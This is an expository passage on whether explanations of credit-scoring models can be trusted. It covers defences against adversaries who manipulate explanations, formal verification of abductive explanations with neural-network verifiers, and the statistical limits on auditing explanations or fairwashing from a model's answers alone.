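### Adversaries who know the defence

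A defence that works only while it is secret gives little protection, because a bank that describes its explainer to customers or regulators also describes it to adversaries. The evidence on whether a defence still works once adversaries know about it differs from one defence to another.

| Defence | What the adversary in the test or proof knows | Does it help if the provider is dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
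| SmoothGrad | The model's weights | No |
| R2ET and softplus | The weights of the defended model | No |
| Higher learning rate | The weights of the defended model | No |
| Anomaly detection for LIME and SHAP | Neither the explainer nor the time of the audit | Yes, within limits |
| Pixel certificates | Anything, for changes within the radius | No |
| EnsembleSHAP's certificate | Anything, for changes to at most $T$ features | No |

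Knowing the model's weights is useful only if the search optimises the right objective. Chen and colleagues ran one search to move explanations as far as possible in ordinary distance and another to displace the top features. On COMPAS, undefended explanations kept 99.7% of their top features against the distance search and 84.2% against the ranking search. On the ADHD brain networks, the figures were 81.1% and 45.5%. A bank that ran only the distance search might therefore have concluded that it needed no defence.

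Some defences also appear to work because they make a weakness harder for an attacker's search to find, without removing it. The early version of the R2ET paper reports no sign of this. An adversary who has the weights of a trained defence generally gains little from also knowing the method, because the defence consists of those weights. Within its range, a certificate holds against every adversary, whatever they know about the defence, because it is a proof.

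The evidence is weakest for anomaly detection, where an informed adversary matters most. Carmichael and Scheirer assume a provider who doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place. They didn't test a provider who prepares for their detector or manipulates answers only occasionally, and they cite work suggesting that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. They advise auditors to spread out their queries to avoid making the provider suspicious, but an auditor may not manage that, since reliable detection took about 1,000 artificial inputs per record.

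The other defences only cover changes to the input, and a dishonest provider can skip them. If the bank's explanation was misleading to begin with, a certificate only guarantees that slight changes to the application won't change the explanation much, so it will still be misleading.

Even anomaly detection relies partly on the provider, because the detector learns what normal decisions look like from the model's answers to the auditor's real records. If those answers all came from a clean model kept for inspection, they would be consistent with each other and the detector would find nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor would need to compare them with decisions that customers actually received.

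## Can an explanation be proved true of the model?

Even 3,000 tests without a failure don't rule out failures on inputs that weren't sampled. For one kind of explanation, software can instead prove that certain features, at their current values, are enough to determine the model's decision for every input in a stated range. This takes seconds or minutes for small models, but it took more than an hour per image for the largest network so far, and the results were inconclusive for many of the pixels the software listed.

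### Features that settle the decision

An abductive explanation is a set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the same output however the others vary within a stated range. Let $f(x)$ be the model's decision on application $x$, and let $\Omega(x)$ contain every altered application in the range. A set of features $X$ is an abductive explanation if

$$\forall x' \in \Omega(x):\quad \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x).$$

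A proof shows that every application in the range that matches this one on all the features in $X$ gets the same decision. An anchor is a similar rule, but Ribeiro and colleagues estimated its precision from samples and accepted 95%, so some matching applications could get a different decision.

The full application is always a valid explanation, because the model's decision can't change once every feature is fixed. That explanation is useless, so researchers look for smaller sets of features. An explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no valid explanation has fewer features.

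The refused applicant with 570 points is 30 short of a loan. Suppose four of her features can vary and the other 16 stay fixed.

| Feature | Applicant | Range | Most points it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £20,000 to £40,000 | 20 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 to 3 | 15 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £8,000 to £16,000 | 12 |
| Years at address | 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 |

With her income fixed, the other three features can add at most 29 points, so the refusal is certain. Income alone is therefore an abductive explanation, and it is the minimum one. Late payments and debt together also form an abductive explanation, because income and years at address can add only 22 points. Dropping either feature breaks the guarantee, so this explanation is minimal but not minimum.

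The first explanation means that she wouldn't get the loan even if she cleared one late payment, paid off £4,000 and stayed at her address for two more years. The second means that earning £10,000 more and staying for two more years wouldn't be enough either.

### What a neural-network verifier does

On a scorecard, a few sums settle the matter. In a neural network the features interact, and checking a guarantee takes a program called a neural-network verifier. (It is a tool that the verifier, the person checking the explanation, might use.) The user gives it a network, an input, the features that can vary and how far. It returns one of three answers:

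- **Proved:** no input in the range changes the decision.
- **Counterexample found:** here is an input in the range that does change it.
- **Undecided:** the program ran out of time.

To prove a guarantee, the program calculates bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the chosen decision scores higher than every alternative even in the worst case the bounds allow, the decision can't change. The bounds contain every possible value but are often wider than necessary. Suppose one neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, and another outputs 1 minus that number. Their sum is always 1, but a program that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate that the sum is between 0 and 2.

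When the bounds are too loose and a search for counterexamples finds nothing, the program splits the problem. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. The program considers these two cases separately, and because the neuron's function is linear in each, the bounds tighten. If they are still too loose, it splits on another neuron. Twenty neurons allow about a million combinations, and 100 allow more than $10^{30}$. The program can settle many branches without splitting on every neuron, but the worst-case number of branches grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so practical programs stop at a time limit.

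The usual method builds an explanation by checking the features one at a time. If the program proves that a feature can vary along with those already freed without changing the prediction, the method frees that feature too. Otherwise, the feature stays in the explanation. A loan model with 20 features needs 20 such checks.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by trying simple interval bounds first. It calls an exact solver only if those fail, and uses the intervals to simplify the solver's task. This cut the time per explanation by up to 89%, with the largest savings on larger networks. The free features can take any value in their domain, so the guarantee is stronger than one covering only a small range around the input. The paper also distinguishes this guarantee from stability certificates, which limit how much an explanation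 changes but don't establish that it is true.

### When the program can't decide

If the check on a feature ends undecided, the usual method keeps the feature in the explanation, just as it would if the check had found a counterexample. The explanation is still valid, but the reader can't tell which features matter and which were kept only because they took too long to check.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small network trained on breast cancer records with nine features. Each free feature can move by up to 0.6. The usual method proves that features 1 to 5 can vary together, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on feature 7. With features 6 and 7 fixed, it proves that feature 8 can vary too, then runs out of time on feature 9. The explanation therefore consists of features 6, 7 and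 9, although the method found a counterexample only for feature 6.

Their alternative, which they call a verifier-optimal explanation, puts undecided features on a separate list and lets them vary in all later checks.

| Feature | Usual method | Verifier-optimal method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Free | Free |
| 6 | In the explanation (counterexample) | Counterfactual |
| 7 | In the explanation (undecided) | Unknown |
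| 8 | Free | Counterfactual |
| 9 | In the explanation (undecided) | Counterfactual |

A "counterfactual" here is a feature for which the program found an actual change of decision. Feature 8 moves from free to counterfactual because feature 7 now varies alongside it. The explanation grows from three features to four, but it separates the counterfactual features from the one on which the program reached no verdict.

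The label "unknown" reflects what the program managed to prove and is a poor guide to how much a feature matters. De Palma and colleagues describe the counterfactual features as more important than the unknown ones, but their own example suggests some caution. Features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary without changing the decision while feature 7 is fixed. If 7 varies as well, the decision can flip. Feature 7 therefore affects the decision, and the usual method was right to keep it.

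The separate list makes counterexamples much easier to find, because more features vary in each check. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons that classifies handwritten digits, the usual method took about four hours per image. It listed 452 of the 784 pixels, all because of a time limit, and found no counterexample for any of them. The new method took 74 minutes and listed 457 pixels, 207 as counterfactuals and 250 as unknown.

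FaVeX, the algorithm that De Palma and colleagues built to compute both kinds of explanation, also saves time across checks. It tests features in batches and switches to one at a time when the batches stop succeeding. It reuses earlier splits, and it starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, changing only the newly freed feature. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, batches alone took 477 seconds per explanation. Reusing splits reduced this to 275 seconds, then adding the narrower search reduced it to 55, and adding the switch to single features reduced it to 30. On the larger networks, reusing splits didn't help.

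### Freeing many features at once

Checking features one by one is slow, but the bank can't safely save time by testing each feature separately with everything else fixed, because features that are irrelevant alone can matter together. Suppose the applicant's income can add 20 points and her late payments can add 15. Neither can overturn the refusal alone, but if the bank frees both, they can add 35 points and she gets the loan.

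Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free whole batches with a certificate that accounts for this. Let $c$ be the network's decision and $i$ an alternative. The program replaces the lead of $i$ over $c$, which may be a complicated function, with a linear function that is never below it anywhere in the range. Contributions to a linear function simply add up, so the worst case for a batch $A$ is

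$$\Phi(A)=\max_{i\neq c}\Big(\bar b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $\bar b_i$ is the value of the linear function at the original input, which is negative if the alternative scores safely below the decision, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that varying feature $j$ can add to it. If $\Phi(A)\le 0$, no alternative can outscore the decision, so all the features in the batch can vary freely without changing it.

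The refused applicant's only alternative is approval, which starts 30 points behind. Freeing late payments, debt and years at address gives −30 + 15 + 12 + 2 = −1, so the certificate allows it, but it doesn't allow freeing income and late payments, which gives +5. With only two possible decisions, freeing the features with the smallest contributions first easily finds the largest batch the certificate allows. With more decisions, the exact problem is hard, but a rule of thumb freed almost as many features in the experiments and ran 9 to 12 times faster.

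The scorecard is linear, so its certificate is exact. A network's linear ceiling can be far too high, especially when every feature varies at once. FAME therefore starts with a ceiling that holds when at most $m$ features vary, frees a batch of up to $m$, and recalculates the ceiling with those features free and up to $m$ more varying. On a small convolutional network for digits, repeating this cut the average explanation from 190 features to 122.

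FAME's explanation is minimal only relative to its own bounds, so a more precise method might remove more features from the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues can check this by passing the remaining features to VeriX+, the leading earlier method, which uses an exact solver. On the same network, this reduced the average explanation to 114 features but increased the time from 6 seconds to 34.

### How FaVeX and FAME compare with VeriX+

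The table gives averages per explanation. The networks and ranges differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair. For the 230,000-neuron network, the sizes include unknown features.

| Method and network | Size, VeriX+ | Size, new method | Time, VeriX+ | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX, digits, 20 ReLU neurons | 71 | 71 | 65 s | 21 s |
| FaVeX, traffic signs, 100 ReLU neurons | 287 | 287 | 477 s | 30 s |
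| FaVeX, digits, 230,000 ReLU neurons | 457 | 457 | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |
| FaVeX, CIFAR-10 photographs, 230,000 ReLU neurons | 733 | 733 | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |
| FAME, digits, 20 ReLU neurons | 280 | 225 | 14 s | 9 s |
| FAME, digits, small convolutional network | 160 | 122 | 57 s | 6 s |
| FAME, traffic signs, 20 ReLU neurons | 313 | 333 | 56 s | 5 s |
| FAME, traffic signs, small convolutional network | 338 | 322 | 185 s | 7 s |

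De Palma and colleagues rebuilt VeriX+'s batch search on their own verification program and gave it the same feature order. As a result, the sizes match and the time savings come from FaVeX's search. Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ with its original exact solver, so part of FAME's speed comes from using a faster, less precise tool.

In three of the four FAME rows, the less precise tool still found smaller explanations than VeriX+. This is possible because VeriX+ guarantees a minimal explanation, which may be much larger than the smallest possible one. The exception is the fully connected traffic-sign network, where FAME's explanations averaged 333 features after repeated rounds but 243 after a single round. This is odd because further rounds should only free more features.

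FAME also ran on ResNet-2B, a compact network with connections that skip layers, using CIFAR-10 photographs. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. A single round freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full method, although its last step can't remove any pixels from the free set. With either figure, the explanation contains more than half the image.

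### Ranking features by their worst case

EVA, a method from 2023, uses the same kind of bounds to rank features instead of proving that a set of them is enough. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don’t Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, first calculate a ceiling on how far any alternative could get ahead of the decision when every feature varies. They then fix a group of features $u$ and calculate the ceiling again. The score of the group is the drop:

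$$\text{EVA}(u)=\overline{AO}(\Omega)-\overline{AO}(\Omega_u),$$

where $\overline{AO}$ is the ceiling, $\Omega$ is the full range and $\Omega_u$ is the range with $u$ fixed. If all four of the loan applicant's features vary, she could end up 19 points above the threshold. With income fixed, the best she could do is 1 point below it, so income scores 20. Late payments score 15, debt 12 and years at address 2.

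On the digits data, EVA had the best deletion score of the methods tested, 0.089 against 0.185 for the next best (lower is better in this version of the test). It produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds. The quality of the bounds mattered a lot, since the score worsened to 0.148 with the loosest ones.

EVA covers the whole range instead of a sample, but it lacks the central guarantee of an abductive explanation. An applicant who sees a list that starts with income and late payments can't tell whether those two features are enough to ensure her refusal. The scores are also estimates, because although each ceiling is certain, the difference between two loose ceilings can be larger or smaller than the true drop.

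For large image networks, Fel and colleagues also do not cover the whole range. They estimate the range of an intermediate layer's outputs from random samples and calculate verified bounds only for the layers after it. On ImageNet photographs they used the penultimate layer, so sampling replaced verification for almost the entire network. The true outputs can fall outside the sampled range, and they acknowledge that this version sacrifices the theoretical guarantees. It took about a minute per image and had the best insertion score but a worse deletion score than plain gradients.

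### Models that make proofs cheaper

The bank can also choose a model that is easier to prove things about. A neural additive model works like the scorecard, except that a small neural network replaces the straight line for each feature:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x_i).$$

The features don't interact, so the program can work out separately how far each one could push the total towards the opposite decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calculates these effects just precisely enough to sort them. It then frees the features with the smallest effects, stopping just before the guarantee breaks. For the refused applicant, this frees years at address, debt and late payments, so only income stays fixed.

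This method always gives a minimum explanation, and because the features are in order, a binary search finds the stopping point. With 20 features, it takes about five checks of the whole model. For an ordinary network, guaranteeing the minimum might require checking a million different sets of features.

On two financial datasets, Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the usual one, which guarantees only a minimal explanation. They ran the usual method with the features in a fixed order, and again with the features in order of sensitivity.

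| Dataset | Additive method | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On HELOC, the new method was slower, but its explanations were little more than a third the size of those from the fixed order.

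The same study gives the best evidence that proofs are worth the time they take. The researchers replaced every proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values, which took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation and gave even shorter lists. A verification program confirmed only 31% of those lists on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC, so relying on dense sampling would have given most customers an explanation that didn't hold. Some failures were inevitable, because a list shorter than the proven minimum can't be enough.

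An additive model can't represent the penalty from the earlier example, in which a short credit history and heavy card use raise the risk only together. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues add terms that depend on several features at once. They prove that finding a minimum explanation then becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each term involves only a small, fixed number of features.

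They offer two ways around this. If the interactions form small separate groups, such as credit history with card use and income with debt, the program can treat each group as a unit and still find a minimum explanation. Otherwise it can apply a stricter test, in which a free feature may take different values in different terms. For example, debt could be £8,000 in one term and £16,000 in another. No real applicant can have both debts at once, so the test covers impossible cases as well as every real one. An explanation that passes is therefore valid, but it may be larger than necessary.

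With separate groups, the average explanation on the German Credit data contained 31% of the features, which would be about six out of 20. Explanations from the usual method contained 55% or 66%, depending on the order. The new method took 216 seconds per explanation, while the usual method took between 27 and 51 minutes. On HELOC, the new method's explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the usual method.

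A bank could easily spend 216 seconds on a proof for one disputed loan. Explaining 9,000 decisions this way would take more than three weeks on one machine, while Hwang and colleagues explained that many with SHAP in about a day.

### What a proof leaves open

The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen range, and a small adjustment to that range can change the explanation. Suppose the bank lets years at address vary by three years instead of two. With income fixed, the other three features can now add exactly 30 points, which is enough for the applicant to get the loan, so income alone is no longer an explanation. If the bank instead limits changes to £4,000 of income, £1,000 of debt, one year and one late payment, the four features can add only 27 points. No change within that range can overturn the refusal, so the explanation contains no features.

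Whoever sets the range can therefore exert a lot of control over the explanation without lying about the model. A regulator and the bank should agree on the range before any dispute, as they should with the other explainer settings.

Even with an agreed range, the bank may have several true explanations to choose from. When years at address can vary by three years, four pairs of features each settle the refusal: income with any one of the others, or late payments with debt. All four have the minimum size, so asking for the shortest explanation doesn't determine which one the applicant receives. In practice, the order in which features are tested often does. On one traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues found that changing only the order changed the average explanation size from 287 pixels to 852.

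An abductive explanation fixes features at their exact values. If it includes an applicant's income of £30,000, the proof covers only applicants who earn exactly that amount. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, then by the standard of Günther and colleagues the explanation rules out nothing about how the model treats a random group of other applicants, because none of them would have that exact income. The guarantee is useful to the applicant, who wants to know which changes won't help, but much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone else.

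The range of inputs that a proof covers normally includes some unlike any real applicant. FAME represents a choice such as tenant or homeowner with yes-or-no fields that can take any value between 0 and 1, so its proofs also cover an applicant whose tenant field is 0.5. The guarantee still holds for real people, but the explanation may include features that are needed only to make the proof hold for impossible ones. If a model treats artificial applications differently from real ones, the explanation could also be true but misleading.

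An explanation can be proved true of the model and still be too long to be useful. Knowing that 457 of an image's 784 pixels are enough to determine the model's prediction tells a reader little, and a list of 15 features out of 20 would be nearly as unhelpful to a loan applicant. The proof guarantees only that the listed features are enough, so a bank could list more than necessary and the guarantee would still hold.

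All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so an applicant can't run them, and a regulator can only if the bank hands the weights over. The regulator must then confirm that the bank uses this model to make its decisions, unless the bank supplies a cryptographic proof of the computation. Verification programs also have rounding tolerances, so even a proved result depends on the software being correct.

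The largest network with a guarantee in these studies has 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues tested it on only three images per dataset, and its developers had trained it to resist small input changes, which makes proofs easier. Language models have billions of parameters, which makes them far too large for these methods.

A loan model with 20 features is a much easier case. FaVeX explained networks with 100 ReLU neurons and hundreds or thousands of inputs in 14 to 48 seconds. If the bank uses a single decision tree, it doesn't need a neural-network verifier, because a program can check every leaf that the free features could reach. Boumazouza and colleagues note that the problem becomes hard again for a forest of trees.

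## Can an outsider check explanations from the model's answers alone?

The proofs in the previous section require the model's weights, which a bank may refuse to hand over. Applicants, journalists and many regulators see only decisions and explanations. They can still test whether the two are consistent, but the number of cases they need depends on how many people each explanation covers. About 10,000 cases are enough to check a rule that covers 8% of applicants, but no realistic number is enough for an explanation that covers only near-copies of one applicant. An auditor who can choose which cases to submit to the model may need far fewer, as long as the bank answers honestly.

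### Pooling decisions and explanations

Suppose a random sample of the bank's customers send their applications, decisions and explanations to a consumer group. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes what the group could learn. The group can't query the model, so it can only test each person's explanation against other people's decisions.

An outsider can check an explanation from the model's answers alone only if the explanation applies to other people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the explanation for applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple model $g_x$ that predicts the decisions in that region. An anchor fits this form exactly, since its region contains everyone who satisfies its rule and its prediction is the same for all of them. Gradients and LIME give a linear model but usually leave the region unstated, so Bhattacharjee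 and von Luxburg treat them as claims about a small ball around the applicant.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom it predicts the wrong decision:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\big].$$

The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ for an acceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

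$$L_\gamma=\Pr_x\big[L(x)\ge\gamma\big].$$

The first section's anchor about income and late payments covers 8% of applicants and has a precision of 0.96, so its local loss is 0.04 and it passes at $\gamma=0.1$. A simple average of local losses would be less useful than the explainability loss, because an average of 5% could mean either that every explanation is slightly wrong or that one applicant in 20 gets an explanation that is wrong for everyone it covers.

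Locality, written $\lambda$, is the share of all applicants that the smallest region covers. A provider can always achieve a local loss of zero by shrinking each region to a single person, but the explanation then adds no information beyond the decision. If a region contained everybody, $g_x$ would have to replace the bank's model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore use locality to measure how hard the audit will be, and don't treat a high or low value as good in itself.

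### Why small regions need so many cases

If a region covers a share $\lambda$ of the population, the consumer group needs about $k/\lambda$ pooled applicants to get $k$ test cases in that region. By the usual sample-size formula, estimating a 10% local loss to within two percentage points takes about 860 people in the region. For the anchor that covers 8% of applicants, the group therefore needs about 10,800 pooled applicants.

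The auditing method that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse works this way. It sets aside one batch of applicants, uses everyone else to test their explanations, and reports the share that fail. They prove that it gives an accurate answer with a pool of at most about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

applicants, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the relative margin of error allowed on the threshold $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ is the margin allowed on the reported share.

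An auditor who tries to use fewer test cases, by combining weak evidence from many regions instead of gathering many cases in each, may be unable to tell how many explanations fail. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3, and compare two banks. At the first bank, every explanation is wrong for 20% of its region, so none fails. At the second, half of the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 40% of their regions, so half fail. If the auditor sees only one test case per region, 20% of the test cases contradict their explanation at both banks, so the auditor can't tell the banks apart. With two test cases per region, both contradict the explanation in 4% of regions at the first bank and 8% at the second, so the auditor can start to tell them apart.

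The proof of the lower bound extends this idea to pairs of situations that look identical until many people fall in the same region. With both margins at 0.01, its construction gives the auditor no information from regions that contain fewer than 24 people. The resulting theorem holds for every auditing method and for any data in which at least one feature is continuous. For any small locality $\lambda$, there is some model and some explainer for which the audit gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time if

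$$n\le\frac{a}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-b\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two margins, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed constants. As the margins shrink, the exponent approaches 1, so both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$.

### Three spheres

Whether this matters in practice depends on how small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which accurate linear explanations can only cover tiny regions. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, each just inside the next. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. The task is to explain an approval on the outer sphere with a ball-shaped region and a flat boundary between approvals and refusals.

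A flat boundary can follow a curved surface only over a small patch. On a larger patch, it puts most people on the middle sphere on the same side as their nearest neighbour on the outer sphere. The model treats those two people differently, so the explanation must be wrong about one of them. For five or more dimensions, the theorem states that the explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most

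$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of the data.

Dimension matters so much because a patch of a given width covers a smaller share of a sphere's surface as the number of dimensions grows. A patch that reaches 30 degrees from its centre covers 1/15 of an ordinary sphere. In 20 dimensions, it covers about one part in 5 million.

The last column of the table applies the earlier requirement of 860 test cases to the largest region that the theorem allows.

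| Dimensions | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Applicants needed to check one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | About 70,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About 17 million |
| 20 | About 1 in 1.16 billion | About 1 trillion |

### What this means for a loan model

A loan model with 20 features won't necessarily behave like the 20-dimensional example in the last row. In that example, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of their radius, so a change too small to notice in an application can flip the decision, and few lenders would want a model that does this. Features such as income and debt also tend to move together, so applicants differ in fewer than 20 independent directions.

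The lower bound is also a worst case. It shows that some model and explainer will defeat the auditor, but not that a typical bank's will. The explainer in the proof predicts the same decision for everyone, including people who received the opposite one. A real auditor would spot those mismatches immediately, and the theorem doesn't cover explainers whose explanations must match the actual decision.

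Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it can be trusted. This seems right for explanations of images, because a heat map of one photograph has little to do with almost any other photograph, though they argue from published examples and don't measure the locality of any real explainer. For loans, "never" is too strong a verdict on checking explanations. They themselves accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features, because the method looks for rules with wide coverage.

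Even then, the smallest region determines the locality, so a few unusual applicants can make the guarantee require a very large number of test cases. The auditing method leaves out any explanation with too few test cases in its region. A bank could therefore keep its worst explanations out of the score by giving them tiny regions. An auditor should report how many explanations were left out, and a regulator could require the bank to state the region and coverage of each explanation.

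The framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP scores don't come with a region or a prediction for anyone else. This audit therefore cannot assess a bank that sends customers SHAP scores.

Passing is also only a minimum requirement for trust. Suppose a rule based on income and another based on sex each predict 96% of the decisions in their regions. A bank could pass by disclosing only the income rule.

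### Explanations that many people share

Auditing is easier when the bank chooses from a limited list of explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures for this case. Consistency is the chance that two people who receive the same explanation receive the same decision. Sufficiency is the chance that someone to whom an explanation applies gets the decision it was used to justify, even if the bank gave that person a different explanation. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that it corresponds directly to their local loss.

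Consistency alone is easy to satisfy. A bank that tells every refused applicant "your income was too low" scores 100% on consistency, because everyone who receives that explanation was refused. A sufficiency check could expose the bank by finding people with equally low incomes who got the loan. The check needs the explanation to make a definite claim, such as "income below £30,000", because otherwise nobody can tell whom it applies to.

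SHAP also has perfect consistency, because two people with identical scores must have identical totals and therefore identical outputs. But any other way of dividing the same total among the features would be perfectly consistent too, even one that gave all the credit to the wrong feature.

To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues compare the model's decision for each person with its decisions for others who share the same explanation. Explanations that appear only once count as failures, so the estimate is too low until most explanations have appeared at least twice. With 50 equally common explanations, their bound limits this shortfall to about 5 percentage points after 150 cases. With 2,000, reaching the same limit takes about 6,000 cases. The bound doesn't include ordinary sampling error. In an experiment on census records, they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both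 the model and its explanation, so the true score was 100%. The estimate reached 90% only after 4,300 cases.

The check is impossible if no two people ever get the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can then give identical explanations on every finite sample, even when one has perfect scores and the other scores 50%. Real SHAP scores rarely match between people because they have so many decimal places. On the census data, their estimated consistency was 2%, and rounding the scores to one decimal place raised it to 95%. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left it at zero, so an auditor has to find a suitable way to group the explanations for each dataset.

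A provider also faces a trade-off between precise rules and checkable ones. For one person in the census data, an anchor with a required precision of 0.5 applied to 7,438 people and held for 95% of them. An anchor with a required precision of 0.95 held for 98% but applied to only 1,690 people, leaving less than a quarter as many to test it on.

The results depend on who is in the sample. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. A bank that starts lending to a new group of customers should therefore repeat the check.

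### Auditors who choose their own questions

A regulator may be able to submit invented applications and see the bank's answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much explanations help such an auditor. The audit assumes that the explanations are true, rather than testing them, and uses them to find out whether the model relies on a particular feature, such as sex.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in that feature until a pair receives different decisions. If 1% of all such pairs would receive different decisions, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

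For a linear model, an auditor needs only one query with a counterfactual explanation to check whether the model uses a feature. The shortest route to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the feature changes in the counterfactual only if its weight isn't zero.

For the refused applicant who is 30 points short, the closest approved application has about £250 more income, 1.9 fewer late payments, £380 less debt and 0.13 more years at the address. Closeness here is measured on only the four features in the first table, with money in thousands of pounds. All four values change, so the model uses all four features.

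The result depends on getting exactly this kind of counterfactual. "Two fewer late payments" is better advice for a customer, but it would lead the auditor to conclude that income doesn't affect the decision. Günther and colleagues pointed out that practical software often can't guarantee the closest counterfactual.

Anchors help less predictably. For a linear model with $d$ features, the auditor needs on the order of

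$$d\,\log\frac{2c}{\epsilon}$$

queries in the worst case, where $\epsilon$ is the share of pairs that the auditor is willing to overlook and $c$ is a constant. That is about as many as without explanations, because a true anchor may cover only applications whose result the auditor could already work out. Typical anchors cover more. In an experiment on the census data, they let the auditor estimate the model's weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

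For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used an application's path through the tree as its explanation. The auditor changes one value on the path at a time to explore other branches, and stops when the feature appears. The table shows the average number of queries the auditor needed to detect the feature.

| Dataset, feature and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
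|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, sex, depth 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, sex, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Census income, gender, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These trees all used the feature. Confirming that a tree doesn't use it can take far longer, because the auditor may have to explore every branch.

The savings depend on an honest provider. Yadav and colleagues accept that if the bank answers every query with a substitute model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. They suggest that the bank give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

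A bank might also give true decisions with false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then test an anchor by drawing applications that satisfy it. Yadav and colleagues' formula requires about 18,400 queries to measure the anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The 300 random pairs, which ignore explanations, take only 600. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie. For a counterfactual, one query confirms that the new application gets a different decision, but showing that no closer application does can be computationally hard.

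### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

The same problem arises when the bank wants to hide discrimination. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. They prove that a single applicant can't expose the lie, because whatever forbidden feature the model uses, the provider can give her an explanation that omits it and is consistent with everything she can check.

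The lie always leaves a contradiction, which is a pair of possible applicants who match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. In the worst case, finding such a pair means searching every possible application. To see how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and replaced real applicants' sensitive features with those of other applicants. Replacing the feature that records sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions, and replacing all four sensitive features changed 4.25%.

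They calculate from these rates that an auditor needs 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction based on sex and marital status, or 160 pairs for all four features together. The formula $(1-p)^n$ from the section on testing gives lower figures, about 1,700 and 106. Even the lower figures are too many for one applicant, but a regulator with automated access could manage either set. The bank could still obstruct the search by limiting the number of queries, and finding no contradiction doesn't prove that none exists.

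Providers can also build a separate, fairer-looking model to explain the decisions of an unfair one, a practice known as fairwashing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can justify unfair decisions about people outside the group it was built to explain, and can work for other unfair models. Testing the explanations on new applicants may therefore not expose the fairwashing. The researchers instead propose measuring the risk by calculating how widely an explanation's apparent fairness can vary while it still closely matches the model's decisions. If it can vary widely, a close match is little evidence that the model is fair.

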